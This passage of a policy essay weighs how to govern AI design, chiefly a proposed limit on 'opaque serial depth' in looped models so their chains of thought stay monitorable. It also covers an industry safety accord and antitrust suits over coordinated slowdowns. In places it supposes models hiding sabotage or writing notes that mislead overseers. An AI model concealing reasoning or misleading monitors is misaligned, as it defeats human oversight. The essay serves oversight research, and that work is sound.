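Astra's critics had an organised network but little else. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to use recurrent depth, and the critics learned about it from a leak. A customer who feared the design could cancel her subscription, but she couldn't submit evidence to anyone who could delay the release.

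Cohen and Suzor don't think everyone should be able to challenge every decision. They also warn that an official complaints procedure can weaken critics' opposition, which is one reason some activists prefer to protest by putting traffic cones on driverless cars. A group that takes part in the procedure should remain free to protest outside it.

### What each measure costs

People who try to steer AI design can start by publishing their reasons, including how unsure they are. Someone who wants to restrict recurrent depth should say how likely she thinks recurrent depth is to make models impossible to monitor, how much performance the restriction would sacrifice, and what evidence would change her mind. A short statement takes a few days to write, and it can be vague about trade secrets, though readers can then check less of it.

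Talking publicly about coordination can also cause legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. If the case succeeds, lawyers will tell the next chief executive to hold such conversations in private, which would make the companies harder to hold to account.

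Disclosing funding and personal ties takes little time. A grant-maker needs only an afternoon to list the applicants she has taught or lived with, so even an emergency is a poor excuse for not disclosing them. Disclosure does take some privacy from donors and employees, and employees who sign public letters may fear for their jobs. These signatories could give their names to a trusted third party, who would publish how many signatories work for each company and who funds the others.

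Funders can also pay people to argue against them. If Coefficient Giving spent 1 per cent of the $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 on critics, at $250,000 a year each, it could employ

10,000,000 / 250,000 = 40 people

That is a lot of critics for a field with a core of a few hundred people. A critic who needs her grant renewed may soften her criticism of the funder, so an outside panel should choose the critics and guarantee their funding for several years. When time is short, two good opponents with two weeks and access to the evidence could still find serious mistakes.

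Decisions take longer when outsiders have a right to contest them. If outsiders have 60 days to object before a company can change a safety norm, a company with a three-month lead could lose two thirds of that lead waiting. Competitors would also file objections just to cause delay. An independent reviewer could dismiss weak objections quickly, and the company could continue reversible work in the meantime. For example, it could train a small looped model but not release a large one.

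An expiry date protects people against a mistaken rule that nobody gets round to repealing. It also means repeating the work of making the rule, and a company that dislikes the rule may simply wait for it to lapse. American law on heritable gene editing shows that a temporary rule can last. Since December 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop regulators from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it has to renew the ban each time. Lawmakers have rarely debated the ban at length, so renewal alone doesn't prove that anyone has reconsidered it.

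Handing binding decisions to a public body is the slowest measure, but the faster ones can't give anyone the right to bind people who disagree. The biologists waited 16 months after Asilomar for federal rules, even though an agency that understood their work already existed. A new AI agency would need engineers, whom companies can pay far more, and it would hold secrets that spies and competitors want. Legislators could also refuse the task or do it badly.

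Urgency can change the order of these steps. Berg's group asked for a halt first and held its meeting seven months later, which was reasonable because the halt was voluntary, temporary and public. If AI companies discovered that a design was hiding sabotage, they could stop using it the same day and explain why the next week. But urgency doesn't justify hiding a conflict of interest or refusing to hand over the decision once a public body is ready to make it.

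### The White House Accord

In September 2026 six leading AI companies accepted some outside checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest.

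The accord makes clear that the companies must explain themselves, but it is much less clear about the standard they must meet. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' promise to check that their controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories will meet to write standards themselves.

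Each company answers mainly to its own board. This is real accountability, because directors can dismiss a chief executive, but their job is to look after the company. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings, and it sets no penalty, only an expectation that the company will fix any problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the accord morally binding. Months earlier, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) said of a plan for federal review that examining a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight, an objection that also applies to the accord.

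The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Journalists can spot a missed deadline much more easily than a broken promise that was vague to begin with. A company that falsely claims to have met a deadline could also face legal consequences, since American regulators can sue companies that deceive their customers.

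The public is consulted late in the process. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and others, and to report within 120 days. If the 120 days began when he announced it on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February, a day after the companies' standards. Another federal scheme, a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, was created by an order of 2 June and is closed to the public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by advocates, asks Trump to publish the framework.

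The accord amounts to a promise by companies to supervise themselves more carefully. It could lead to more, since according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that broke every promise in the accord would be accountable to nobody unless it had also broken a law.

### A limit on hidden computation

A rule about recurrent depth would need a way to measure how much a model computes before it has to write something readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest chain of unreadable steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out. In an ordinary transformer, it is proportional to the number of layers.

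Take an invented model with 100 layers, 60 of which form a loop, and count its depth in layers. The other 40 run once, so

depth = 40 + (60 × number of times round the loop)

A model that goes round its loop twice runs through 160 layers, and one that goes round three times runs through 220, so a limit of 200 would allow the first and forbid the second. If a plan took 1,000 steps, one per layer, the permitted model would need seven passes and the forbidden one five. The permitted model would therefore have to write down its progress at least six times, and the forbidden one at least four.

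The limit of 200 is both a technical choice and a value judgement. A limit of 250 would allow the third loop and perhaps a better model, but would mean two fewer readable notes.

The people who supply the measure also have interests to declare. The measure first appeared on the blog of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist drafted the 2026 proposal against opaque designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) sets out a version that companies can calculate before training, which could save them from paying to train a forbidden model. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and the limit would bind Google. These ties don't make the measure wrong, but a critic with no connection to Redwood or Google should test it. The paper warns that measuring depth is no substitute for testing monitorability, since a model within the limit could still write notes that mislead its overseers.

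OpenAI could adopt the limit tomorrow as its own norm, without asking the public. To be accountable for it, the company should publish the figure of 200, explain the choice, and estimate what it is giving up. It should make one executive responsible for the limit and give a board committee the power to hold back a model that breaks it. Employees should be able to report a breach to an outside evaluator without risking their jobs, which matters more after the dismissals.

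Checking is the hard part, because publishing a model's exact depth would reveal something about its architecture to competitors. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could publish only whether the model passes. The DeepMind method calculates an upper bound on depth, so a model whose bound is under 200 certainly complies, while one whose bound is over 200 might still comply and should be examined more closely. Even Anthropic's embedded evaluators don't normally see its architectures, so the company would have to change that policy before they could check depth.

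Outsiders can't easily check this themselves. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its recent reasoning models only summaries of their chains of thought, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. A university researcher could use that text to test whether the reasoning is readable, but she couldn't use it to find out how many times the model had looped.

OpenAI should also promise 60 days' notice before raising the limit, publish its answers to serious objections, and review the figure with each new generation of models.

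The same limit becomes much harder to justify when Google, Anthropic and Meta adopt it by agreement. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the people suing over the alleged slowdown object to companies slowing down jointly, but not to one company doing so by itself. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

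A shared limit on depth could face the same problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output or innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of the risk. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), lawyers disagree about whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel or whether companies need clearer guidance.

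Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also suspicious. A broad exemption would be a mistake because it would protect talks about prices and release dates as well as loops.

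The companies would do better to describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, an option that Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. The head of the department's antitrust division has said that any leading AI company with a concern "would get a meeting". The request should cover only the limit on depth and leave each company free to decide everything else about its models. A favourable answer wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, though it might discourage one.

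Antitrust lawyers would examine the agreement's effect on competition, but their approval wouldn't make it legitimate, because they wouldn't assess whether the public wants to trade performance for two more readable notes. The companies would still need approval from a public body that could later revoke it, and a citizen panel could advise that body on the trade-off. Small developers, open-weight developers and customers should help write the terms, because a group with identical interests can easily begin to collude. The companies should fund critics of the limit through an outside panel and let anyone submit evidence against the limit.

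If the companies start in an emergency without that approval, the agreement should lapse unless the public body approves it within six months. Even with approval, it should lapse after two years. A company that breaks the limit should have to disclose the breach publicly and face suspension from the group. These penalties are mild because private companies shouldn't fine each other.

Congress could set a legal standard for catching sabotage, such as 90 of every 100 attempts, and have an agency turn it into a limit on depth. The agency's engineers would publish their evidence and answer comments, and a developer could ask a court to overturn a limit that lacked good support.

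The law should allow a company to exceed the limit if it proves it can monitor its models just as well in another way. It should also exempt small developers until their models could do serious harm. Government inspectors would need to see architectures, so Congress would have to pay for good security and punish officials who leak them.

All this could take a year or more. In an emergency, Congress could enact a temporary limit and let the agency replace it later. Foreign governments could comment before the agency's limit took effect. The limit would expire on a set date unless Congress voted to keep it, so Congress could let it lapse if looped models proved as easy to monitor as others.
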